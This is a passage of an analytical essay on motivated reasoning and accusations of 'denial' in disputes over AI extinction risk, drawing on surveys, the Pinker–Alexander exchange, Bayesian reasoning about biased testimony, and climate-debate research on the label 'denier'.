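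Self-interest can also explain opposite claims about the danger. Yampolskiy argues that money leads the industry to play it down, while Kayser-Bril argues that the industry gains by playing it up. If a company's interests could explain either claim, they are weak evidence of why it made the one it did.

A better study would follow young researchers who had job offers from AI companies. It would record their forecasts before they decided and again afterwards, then compare those who accepted with those who declined. It would do the same for people with offers from safety organisations. If a stake in AI changes beliefs, the groups' forecasts should diverge even on questions where employees have no inside information. Paying participants for accurate forecasts of events in the following year would discourage them from just repeating their employer's view.

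### Fearing AI and using it

It is doubtful that the general public dismisses warnings about AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In the survey, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that people would lose control of it. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

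Many people must therefore both expect AI to destroy humanity and find it helpful. If chatbot users were as worried as everyone else, at least 38% of them (53 + 85 − 100) held both opinions. SmarterArticles describes someone who reads a senior safety researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone within ten years and then, quite possibly within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email.

People who worry about AI but still use chatbots could be in implicatory denial, but their chatbot use is weak evidence of it. They can consistently believe that a tool is useful today and that its successors are dangerous. One customer giving it up would also make almost no difference to how fast companies develop AI. As with nuclear war, people can stay worried and carry on as usual without deceiving themselves.

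The survey answers may also be weaker evidence of concern than they seem. One person might use "somewhat likely" for a chance of 20% and another for 70%, and people can agree with an alarming statement without having to do anything about it. The 53% would include people who have barely thought about AI as well as people who lie awake worrying about it. The gap between belief and behaviour would then reflect weak opinions rather than strong ones that people are suppressing.

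Researchers looking for implicatory denial would have to study actions that take little effort and might help. They could ask people who expect AI to destroy humanity whether they would support strict regulation, sign a petition or read a short guide to what their representatives could do, and then ask the same about a danger that worries them equally but does not involve a product they enjoy. If people refused only in the case of AI, their refusal would be harder to explain by powerlessness or a lack of time.

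Some people had acted, despite the premise in the SmarterArticles piece's title that nobody has moved. Futrelle reports that Coxon's post set off new demands in Washington for regulation. Within days, two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, announced that they were leaving for METR, an AI safety organisation. Unlike most of the people YouGov questioned, these people were in a position to do something.

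## Do those who give the warnings have motives too?

Motivated reasoning can also lead people to believe that a catastrophe is coming. Their friends may admire those who take the danger seriously, their salaries may depend on taking it seriously, or they may find the story gripping. In the autumn of 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off weeks of news coverage about AI and human extinction, critics attributed all of these motives to the people giving the warnings.

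Several critics suspected the companies' motives. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of extinction "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing the harm AI already does. She asked whether the warnings were hype to attract investment. She also found their timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres was growing and schools were starting to ban AI from classrooms. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejected such charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He thought the most popular charge was that companies want rules under which only a few large, well-connected firms may build AI.

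Others point to status as a motive. In an October 2026 article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the technology industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. In this myth, the danger of AI proves its makers' genius.

Critics also attribute the warnings to group loyalty and the appeal of stories about the end of the world. Many of the people who first worried about AI belong to the rationalist movement, a network devoted to clear thinking, or to effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, accuses the rationalists of incubating "salvation stories". Its chapters include "The prophet", about the movement's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and "Follow the money". Lennard likewise finds "theological overtones" in the idea of a threshold that leads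 to either destruction or salvation.

A warning can resemble a religious story and still be true. H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs may be why Leo Szilard took the chain reaction seriously before most physicists did, but the novel had no bearing on whether one was possible.

### Did AI companies invent the fear?

Ball's subtitle describes the extinction story as "imposed by the AI industry itself", but in the article he also mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking and a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Neither man had an AI company to promote, and the book came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

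Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, to show that the fear extends beyond the companies. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently take away nearly all of its power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part in the survey. About 15% of the researchers contacted for the 2023 version responded. The *FAQ* by AI Impacts, which ran the survey, addresses this possible bias. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not its dangers. About 10% of respondents said the social impact of very advanced AI had been a particular interest. Those who had thought about it little or hardly at all gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or something similar, the same as the whole group. The median for extremely bad outcomes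 was also 5% in 2016, years before ChatGPT.

These answers count against the charges of company interest and group loyalty, since someone who has barely thought about a subject is unlikely to belong to a movement built around it. Field found that experts who know less about AI safety worry less, but these answers suggest that the difference is fairly small.

However, people who have hardly considered a question may give unreliable answers. AI Impacts mentions another study in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when researchers showed them examples of rare events and asked for odds of "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that someone who meant a tiny chance would probably have typed 0% or 1%. The survey question also combines extinction with permanent loss of power, so the answers cannot show how many researchers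 expect people to die. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published report of the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

Alexander goes further and says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders. A survey mostly of academics cannot establish that by itself. AI Impacts says that respondents from industry and from universities both gave medians of at least 5%, but one group's median could still be well above the other's. Field's survey was too small to show whether such a gap exists.

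Some of the people Alexander lists gave up a good deal to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. That is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that no motive influenced him, because people also give up money for the respect of their friends. Alexander's other examples are less independent than he suggests. He says that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, was not affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn about AI. Yoshua Bengio now leads a non-profit whose funding depends on concern about safety.

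If companies were exaggerating the power of AI to sell it, their forecasts should have turned out much too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while AI researchers, the public and people with excellent records in political forecasting all expected too little progress. Todd's own earlier forecasts were also too low. This is evidence against the charge that companies hype what AI can do. It doesn't test what their leaders say about extinction, since a person can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will cause extinction.

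Lennard concedes that AI shares fell during the warnings, which is evidence against the theory that executives were trying to raise share prices. But a few days of trading cannot rule out a self-interested motive, because executives might expect to gain later from regulation.

### The timing test

Alexander also argues that if business interests had created company leaders' fear, the fear should have appeared after they acquired those interests. But Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, did not yet work in technology in October 2013, when he took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity.

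In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that rival organisations could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. In a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. At that point, Amodei's fear seems to have hindered OpenAI's business rather than helped it.

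The test is useful, but it rules out only one of the ways in which an interest can affect a belief:

| | Before the company | While running it | If the evidence of danger weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interest created the belief | Unworried | Worried | Still worried |
| The evidence supports the belief | Worried | Worried | Less worried |
| The belief came first and the interest now sustains it | Worried | Worried | Still worried |

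Amodei's early statements are evidence against the explanation in the top row. They don't help us choose between the other two, because under both he would worry before and after he had a company. Someone who fears AI may found a company to build it more carefully, and then find it hard to stop believing in the danger that justified the company. Ball suggests something similar when he says that the industry's leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

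The interest may also affect one part of the belief more than another. A company that presents itself as careful gains if AI is dangerous enough for care to matter, but not so dangerous that even a careful company should stop. Its leaders therefore have a motive to believe both that AI is dangerous and that they can control it. Alexander's evidence concerns only the danger. To investigate the belief about control, a historian could collect what founders wrote about the prospects of controlling AI before and after they started their companies, and compare them with people who held similar views at the outset but never joined a company.

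The early dates are little evidence about other motives. Amodei's 2013 discussion took place among people who were already enthusiastic about AI safety, so they could have influenced him long before he had his own company. Lennard's main complaint also doesn't depend on when the warnings began. She sets aside what executives believe and argues that their warnings draw attention away from existing harms, which could happen even if every executive were sincere.

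### Who promotes the charge?

Some people who accuse the warners of serving paid interests have interests of their own. Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and trying to link AI safety to the "woke left". All nine increased sharply after the Anthropic resignation.

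Very active accounts included those of Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with links to the AI industry. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work, also took part, as did the White House. President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

A sudden rise in hostile posts does not show that anyone coordinated them, because a widely reported resignation would provoke critics anyway. Johnston also looked for accounts that were already spreading the charge, so his sample cannot show how common industry ties are among critics in general. He found some critics with no known ties, including a few on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype. Because such critics exist, naming the companies that benefit from the charge is not enough to dismiss it.

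The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus judged the warning separately from the person who gave it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the idea that AI will soon wipe out humanity. But he also objects to false claims about how long the researcher who resigned had worked at Anthropic, and to a thread that called the researcher a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thinks the researcher was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, but that other parts of his warning were speculative or outside his expertise.

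### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued about AI in public from September to November 2026. They agree on a good deal and both value careful reasoning, but they also criticised each other's behaviour. Their exchange shows how easily a dispute about a danger becomes a dispute about the people arguing.

Pinker had already criticised the people who warn about AI. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that they build long chains of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". He also said that they shared this bad habit, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

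The complaint about chains of reasoning is an argument anyone can check. If a forecast needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A defender of the forecast can reply that the steps are more likely than that, or that several routes lead to the same disaster. The calculation doesn't depend on who belongs to which community.

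On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in a letter, Alexander replied in October, and Pinker published a much longer response in November. The main points divide as follows:

| | About the arguments | About the person |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander, September | Pinker should defend his position against someone who will push back. | Pinker has promoted claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. |
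| Pinker, September | Most doom scenarios are "preposterous", and intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. | Alexander is brilliant and honest, but takes criticism of an idea as an attack on himself. |
| Alexander, October | Each generation of AI is more capable than the last, and nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below human level. | Pinker is being stubborn, and his public writing on AI is "dishonorable". |
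| Pinker, November | Forecasts of doom depend on a mistaken idea of intelligence, and their probabilities are "moods with decimal points". | Alexander is a "blogger extraordinaire". |

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker denies having called Alexander names such as "paranoid", apologises for any accidental offence and says he is puzzled by the accusation about men and lifestyles. The accusation covered both what Pinker had said and what he had "boosted" from others, but a person may share an article without endorsing every insult in it.

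In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), Alexander promises to answer Pinker's arguments before "directly impugning your honor". He responds to Pinker's view of intelligence by pointing out that abilities tend to rise together. People, apes and rats that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and AI systems that are better at translation are also better at writing poetry and forecasting politics. He adds that in 2019, 2022 and 2023 Pinker doubted further progress. In 2022, for example, Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail at simple sums, but they soon managed them. By 2026 an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow.

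These failures are good evidence against Pinker's forecasts but weaker evidence that he is stubborn, because someone who sincerely thinks of intelligence as a collection of separate skills won't expect success at one to predict much about success at the next. "Dishonorable" is a harsh judgment of how Pinker argued, not of why he believes what he does. Alexander's earlier advice was more detached. In a post quoted on *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations, he told readers to treat Pinker as "a black box" that produces ideas for them to evaluate, and not to worry about whether to respect him.

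*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills almost everyone. Pinker remarks that the year Alexander and his co-authors thought most likely, 2027, was only about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030, and he acknowledges that their median dates were later than 2027. A year can be the most likely one with a probability of only 15%, if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other years.

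Alexander and Pinker may be closer on policy than their tone suggests. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, observes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. It says their real disagreement is about what kind of thing AI is.

### What does a failed forecast show about motive?

If *AI 2027* proves wrong, critics will probably ask what its authors gained from it. People could have asked the same about the British novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow. In December 1960 he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. He called this a certainty and said, "I am saying this as responsibly as I can." Over the next ten years, nobody used a nuclear weapon in war and no accidental nuclear explosion occurred.

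Snow was describing what would happen if countries failed to restrict their nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop testing. People who quote him can easily leave out that condition. The 1963 test ban was a start, but testing continued underground and the superpowers kept building weapons. China tested its first bomb in 1964, roughly as he had expected. Whether countries failed in the way he described is therefore open to argument, but "certainty" was too strong in any case.

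Snow had a reason to exaggerate. He wanted an agreement, which carried some risk that the other side would cheat, and he argued that a sane person would choose a risk over a certain disaster. If he had put the chance of disaster at 20%, his listeners would have had to weigh one risk against another. A campaigner who privately put the chance at 20% but called disaster certain would be doing the reverse of strategic denial. But someone who sincerely but wrongly believed disaster was certain would have given the same speech. The failure of the forecast doesn't show which explanation is right. Private letters or diaries could help, as internal documents did for General Groves and ExxonMobil.

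It also cannot show that the risk was small. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is constant:

chance of no war = (1 − yearly risk)^number of years

| Yearly risk | Chance of ten years without war | Chance of eighty years without war |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 45% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.02% |

Even at a risk of 10% a year, which most people would find intolerable, the 1960s had about a one-in-three chance of passing without a nuclear war. Someone who began the decade thinking that 1% and 10% were equally likely to be the true figure should have ended it about 72% confident in the lower one, which is a substantial change but far from proof. Eight decades without nuclear war are strong evidence against a constant risk of 10%, but they are quite compatible with a risk of 1%, which would still make war more likely than not over the same period.

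Nobody would be left to confirm a correct warning of extinction, so every such warning whose date has passed must look like a false alarm to the people who remember it. A long list of failed prophecies is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year and claims to be certain, but it cannot show that the danger was imaginary.

### Are both sides equally biased?

If people on both sides of these disputes have motives, whose judgement do those motives distort more? The closest large body of evidence comes from American politics. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), the psychologist Peter Ditto and his colleagues combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In a typical experiment, people judged two versions of the same information, one favouring their own political side and one favouring the other. For example, they might rate the methods of a death penalty study in versions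 that differed only in their conclusion.

Both liberals and conservatives judged the version they welcomed more favourably. The average correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Squaring these correlations shows that whether a version was welcome explained about 6% of the variation in people's judgements, so the bias was modest on both sides.

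Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected in *False Equivalence* (2019) that such experiments do not isolate bias. A person with good grounds for thinking that the death penalty deters nobody can reasonably be more suspicious of a study that finds the opposite. Because of this same identification problem, two groups could have the same average score even if one reasons more honestly than the other. Baron and Jost also cited other research in which conservatives and liberals differed, for instance in how far they rely on intuition rather than reflection.

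The averages also depend on which topics the researchers chose. Including more issues on which one side feels strongly could have produced a different balance. The figures don't apply directly to disputes about catastrophe, because liberals and conservatives are not the same groups as people who warn about AI and people who doubt them.

Even conclusive evidence that both sides are equally biased would not show which is right. Suppose that bias leads opponents of a dam to overestimate the chance that it will burst by ten percentage points, and supporters to underestimate it by the same amount. If the true chance is 40% and both sides otherwise judge the evidence correctly, the opponents will say 50% and the supporters 30%. If the opponents have also read a faulty engineering report that adds another 20 points, they will say 70%, and the supporters will be much closer to the truth, though just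 as biased.

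## When is it fair to explain an opponent's view as denial?

The two sides in the dispute over the dam could correctly accuse each other of bias, but that wouldn't help anyone find out whether the dam will burst. The writer C. S. Lewis thought that people often explain an opponent's error without first showing that it is one, and he named the habit "Bulverism" after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In Lewis's story, which Worldview Bulletin quotes, Bulver is five when he hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he need never refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain how they went astray.

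In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis compared an argument to a sum, which people can check only by working through it. He thought that anyone who found a mistake could then look for "the psychological causes of the error". A campaigner who wants to explain why an engineer thinks AI is harmless should therefore first check the engineer's arguments for mistakes.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. A man who becomes afraid of flying after a nightmare has no good reason for his fear, but his plane may still have a cracked wing. Lewis made a related distinction, quoted in a comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). All beliefs have causes, and some of those causes are reasons. A Bulverist assumes that his own beliefs rest on reasons and that his opponent's have only causes. Many beliefs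 have both. An engineer may think an AI system is safe because she has tested it for a year, and also because she owns shares in the company. Her test results are still evidence after we learn about the shares.

### Diagnoses that no answer can refute

The philosopher Karl Popper recalled in *Science* that admirers of theories such as Marx's and Freud's saw confirmation everywhere once they had been converted. They thought that people who disagreed were refusing to see an obvious truth, either because of their class interest or because of repressions that still needed treatment. If believers explain all disagreement this way, no objection can count against the theory.

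Freud discussed this objection in a 1937 paper. *Konstruktionen in der Analyse* (2021), a bilingual commentary on the paper, describes the critic Freud imagined, who accuses analysts of playing "heads I win, tails you lose" because they claim to be right if a patient accepts an interpretation and call it resistance if the patient rejects it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud defended treating a "no" as a possible defence, but said that analysts also relied on other signs. This is a fair answer if those signs could turn out either way and the analyst says beforehand what result would prove him wrong. The psychologists who took reports of overwhelming fear as evidence that people were in denial about nuclear war had not said beforehand what would prove them wrong.

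A story about someone's motives can also usually be reversed, as when critics of AI companies blamed self-interest for both reassurance and alarm. Such a story is useful only if it predicts something the reverse story does not, for instance that a nuclear engineer became more confident about reactors soon after a power company hired her.

### How much should bias reduce trust?

Lewis's advice works best for people who can check the disputed claim themselves. Few can check a climate model or judge whether an AI system could escape its developers' control, so they have to decide whom to trust. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, points out that we get most of our beliefs from other people and have no time to check them all. One way to deal with this is to give less weight to what biased people say. Doing so does not commit the genetic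 fallacy, because it reduces our trust in a report but leaves open whether the report is true.

A calculation shows how large the discount should be. Suppose a listener thinks that a danger is as likely to be real as not. She consults a sceptic who judges on the evidence, and who dismisses a real danger 20% of the time and an unreal one 80% of the time. If he dismisses this one, Bayes' rule gives:

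chance that the danger is real = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%

She then learns that he works for the company whose technology is in question. She thinks there is a 60% chance that he would dismiss the danger whatever the evidence, and a 40% chance that he judges as before. He would therefore dismiss a real danger 68% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) and an unreal one 92% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8). The result is now:

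chance that the danger is real = 0.68 ÷ (0.68 + 0.92) = 42.5%

| Chance that he would dismiss it regardless | Her estimate if he dismisses the danger | Her estimate if he accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 42.5% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | (he never does) |

A spokesman's bias weakens his testimony, but it does not make his dismissal of a danger evidence that the danger is real. Even if he were certain to dismiss the danger whether or not it was real, a listener who had put its probability at 50% would stay at 50%. She would be wrong to reason that "he would say that, so it must be true." There are exceptions. For example, if a firm hired a spokesman only when its product harmed people, his denials would be a bad sign, but the listener would need to know that the firm hired this way.

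Bias does not weaken a concession. If a biased sceptic accepts the danger, he must have been judging on the evidence, so his judgment counts as much as an unbiased person's. For the same reason, it is especially notable when someone whose career depends on warnings says that a danger is smaller than they feared.

The discount can be larger for a group. Suppose five sceptics each judge the danger separately and all dismiss it. If each has his own 60% chance of being biased, the listener's estimate of the probability of danger should fall to about 18%. But if they all work for the same company, and pressure from their employer would sway either all of them or none, it should fall only to 45%. That is a smaller drop than one sceptic alone would justify, because their unanimity suggests that the pressure is at work. The same calculation applies to five colleagues at a safety organisation who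 all say that the danger is real.

### Where does the 60% come from?

The listener needs some evidence that the sceptic is biased, besides his disagreement with her. Ballantyne examines four ways people come to judge that an opponent is biased.

The easiest way to explain an opponent's view as denial is to start from one's own opinion: I am right, so he is wrong, and since he is clever and well informed, only bias can explain his mistake. Ballantyne calls this "dogmatic dismissal". Anyone could use it to dismiss any opponent, even one who knows far more. A definition of denial that covers everyone who sees no danger in AI encourages this reasoning.

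The case for calling an opponent's view denial is stronger when the evidence is so good that anyone who has seen it ought to accept it. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who notes that some members of the Flat Earth Society are clever and know about the photographs from space. Their refusal to accept that the Earth is round needs an explanation, and bias is a plausible one. Ballantyne thinks the same applies to scientists with oil industry funding who deny certain claims about human-caused climate change. But he expects this method to be of little use in most disputes, because the evidence is rarely so compelling. No evidence that strong supports forecasts that AI will cause human extinction.

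People can also point to something that tends to distort judgement. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, you attend a school music contest and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, but you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own. Ballantyne points out that the father might be a professional judge trained to avoid favouring his own students. So after finding a source of bias, you also have to look for anything that might correct it, which people seldom do for their opponents.

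ExxonMobil's records show that its scientists forecast warming about as well as independent scientists did, so money from an oil company is a harder case of bias than Ballantyne takes it to be. A listener who dismissed the forecasts because of the scientists' employer would have ignored good evidence. The scientists' training and academic co-authors may have corrected for the company's interests, and the listener would have had to know about both to judge how far to trust the forecasts.

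Finally, people may reason that somebody in the dispute must be biased and that they are not. The philosopher Richard Fumerton says he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, and that this sometimes entitles him to discount their disagreement. He admits that he risks "sounding like a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne replies that most people think the same about themselves.

### The bias blind spot

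Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students, without using the word "bias". One was taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed each bias. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

Stanford students might be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their own classmates. If the ratings had been accurate, the two averages should have been about equal. The students rated themselves 5.05 on average and their classmates 5.85, although the gap was clear for only four of the eight biases. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport produced a similar result.

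The students rated themselves as slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, so they did not think they were better in every way. People usually notice these failings at the time or soon afterwards, but bias is hard to notice. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that their answers were accurate after reading how a bias could have affected those answers.

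These were small studies, mostly of students at one university, but later researchers have often found the same thing, even in children, according to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022). Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main causes besides people's wish to think well of themselves. People check themselves for bias by examining their own thoughts, where it seldom shows. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who sees it differently is biased. In an experiment that Ballantyne describes, students thought the president was more biased by self-interest if they opposed the American invasion of Iraq than if they supported it.

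Ballantyne compares the problem to flying a small plane at high altitude. Lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's judgement while leaving her sure that she is thinking clearly. If she knows this, she should not trust her calculation of the remaining fuel just because it looks right to her. She needs an oxygen detector. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues tested the effect on themselves in a steel chamber. Two of them planned to stay for an hour. One of the two wrote indignantly in the notes that "some bastard has turned tap" after onlookers saw that they were both blue and shaking and let in more air.

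Nobody has a reliable way to detect bias. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own first opinion, but Ballantyne warns that this can leave people more convinced that they were right. He concludes that people should hold controversial opinions less confidently, because they have fewer good grounds for discounting their opponents than they think. Journal editors step aside when they have a personal interest in a decision, and he would like a similar rule for beliefs, although he is unsure how it would work. One possibility is to ask people with no stake in a dispute to assess the reasoning on both sides, with the conclusions removed.

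The research shows that people tend to underrate their own bias, though some of them will be less biased than their opponents. A campaigner who knows about this tendency can still accuse a sceptic of denial, but her sense of being fair-minded is not evidence for the charge.

### Signs that a dismissal is motivated

Motivated reasoning sometimes shows up as a double standard, which other people can check for. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* gives the example of Dana, who wants to keep $20 she gained from a seller's mistake and so accepts feeble excuses for saying nothing. An observer could ask whether she would accept the same excuses from a seller who had overcharged her. Similarly, a sceptic who rejects an alarming survey of AI researchers because only 15% of them replied should also reject a reassuring survey with the same response rate. This test has a weakness, because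 people can reasonably demand more evidence for a claim that surprises them. It is fairer if the sceptic says, before seeing the results, what would change his mind.

Another sign of denial is that people's beliefs vary with what they have to lose, even when they are equally well informed. But people also choose jobs that suit their beliefs, so researchers would have to measure those beliefs before and after people acquire a stake in the issue.

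Private statements that contradict public ones are stronger evidence, as in ExxonMobil's case, but outsiders seldom see them. A private remark can also be a passing doubt or a guess, and someone who voices a worry to colleagues and later decides it was unfounded has not been dishonest.

Researchers can also pay people for accurate answers. If a sceptic's estimate of a danger rises when he can earn money for being right, his earlier answer was probably careless, or a way of showing which side he was on. An estimate that stays the same is harder to interpret, because larger bonuses mostly did little to reduce wishful thinking in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could not pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so they would have to pay for forecasts of nearer events.

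A sceptic who has sincerely deceived himself will say the same thing in private as in public, and he may not change his answer for money. Internal documents and offers of payment are therefore better for identifying people who do not believe what they say. Checks for double standards, and for beliefs that shift with a new job, are more likely to reveal self-deception. None of these signs shows that the danger is real, so someone still has to assess the evidence for it, as in Lewis's example of checking the sum.

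### Calling people deniers

A campaigner may have good reason to think an opponent is in denial and still do harm by saying so. *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press* notes that "denier" describes someone who knows the truth and refuses to accept it. Some people also hear an allusion to Holocaust denial in the word.

Researchers argued about the word "denier" in 2010, after William Anderegg and his colleagues divided climate researchers into those convinced by the evidence for human-caused warming and those not convinced. "Climate denier" was one of their article's key terms. Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff objected in a letter, quoted in the Breakthrough Institute's *Questioning the Wisdom of Denier Discourse*, that indiscriminate use of terms such as "denier", "skeptic" and "contrarian" would polarise opinion further and reduce media coverage to "tit-for-tat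 finger-pointing".

Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, answered that denialism was an established concept in research. They also said they had sorted people only by their public statements, because they could not judge anyone's motives. This defends their categories well but makes "denier" an odd key term, since the word implies a motive. The Breakthrough Institute's article questions whether research alone established the concept. In its account, journalists and campaigners probably used the word first, sympathetic scholars adopted it, and campaigners then cited the scholars.

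Howarth and Sharman (2015), in *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*, reviewed the research on labels such as "denier" and "alarmist" and concluded that they shut people of all opinions out of constructive discussion. In *Deniers vs alarmists*, a summary for the general public in The Conversation, they argue that labels make it easy to ignore what a person says and encourage both camps to defend their identity. The labels also leave out the many people who have not taken a side.

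Campaigners sometimes use such labels against people who accept the science. The *New York Times* columnist Joe Nocera thought climate change was a serious threat but supported a new oil pipeline for its economic benefits. The climate blogger Joe Romm placed him among the "climate ignorati" and later questioned his sincerity. In Yale Climate Connections' *The List Goes On ... and On ... and On* (2012), Boykoff suggests that people keep using strong labels because doing so rallies their own supporters. Bretter and Schulz (2023), in *Why focusing on "climate change denial" is counterproductive*, add that arguing about denial draws attention away from how to tackle climate change, and that support for particular solutions may depend on how much people value individual freedom.

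These arguments are plausible, but no researcher seems to have tested how the word "denier" affects people who hear it. The closest evidence concerns the term "conspiracy theory". *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* found that online commenters resented the term and often called it a slur, but it also cites experiments in which calling a claim a conspiracy theory did not make people believe it less. "Denier" may likewise offend people without persuading anyone. Researchers could test this by giving sceptics and undecided people the same article about climate change, with "deniers" in half the copies and "people who are unconvinced" in the rest, and measuring whether they were willing to read more.

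A newer experiment tested the assumption, which often accompanies the diagnosis, that sceptics will not listen. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, narrowed 3.6 million news articles down to 60 that people expected to be persuasive. Climate advocates predicted that reading them would not change sceptics' attitudes, and sceptics predicted that it would make other sceptics more sceptical. The researchers then recruited 1,000 American sceptics. Two thirds read one of the 60 articles, and the rest read about an unrelated subject such as space exploration.

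Those who read about climate change became more concerned by just over 0.2 standard deviations, which put the average reader above about 58% of the comparison group. Sceptics as a whole did not report strong negative emotions, though the most committed had mild negative reactions. Support for climate policies did not rise overall, but it did among weaker sceptics. The participants answered straight after reading, so the effect may not have lasted. Even so, many of these sceptics were apparently open to the evidence, and campaigners who dismissed them as in denial would have missed the chance to persuade them.

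### The costs of false balance

Defenders of the word "denier" reply that a politer word can also mislead the public. The review *Counteracting climate denial* acknowledges that others find the term "denial" polarising, but keeps it because "scepticism" blurs the difference between scientific doubt and pseudoscience. A television debate between one climate scientist and one person who rejects the science can also make the experts look evenly divided. Dolan (2025), in *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, reports research in which even brief exposure to misinformation about climate change lowered people's estimates of how far scientists agree. People with lower estimates tended to believe less in human-caused warming.

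Schmid and Betsch, in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, ran six experiments on how audiences respond to someone who denies established science. They found that leaving the denier unanswered made audiences less favourable to behaviour that science supports, such as vaccination. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* describes three further experiments, in which people watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. The researchers did not recruit science deniers, reasoning that deniers are less willing than other people to change their minds. Tohidi and colleagues' results suggest that this view can be too pessimistic, at least for climate change.

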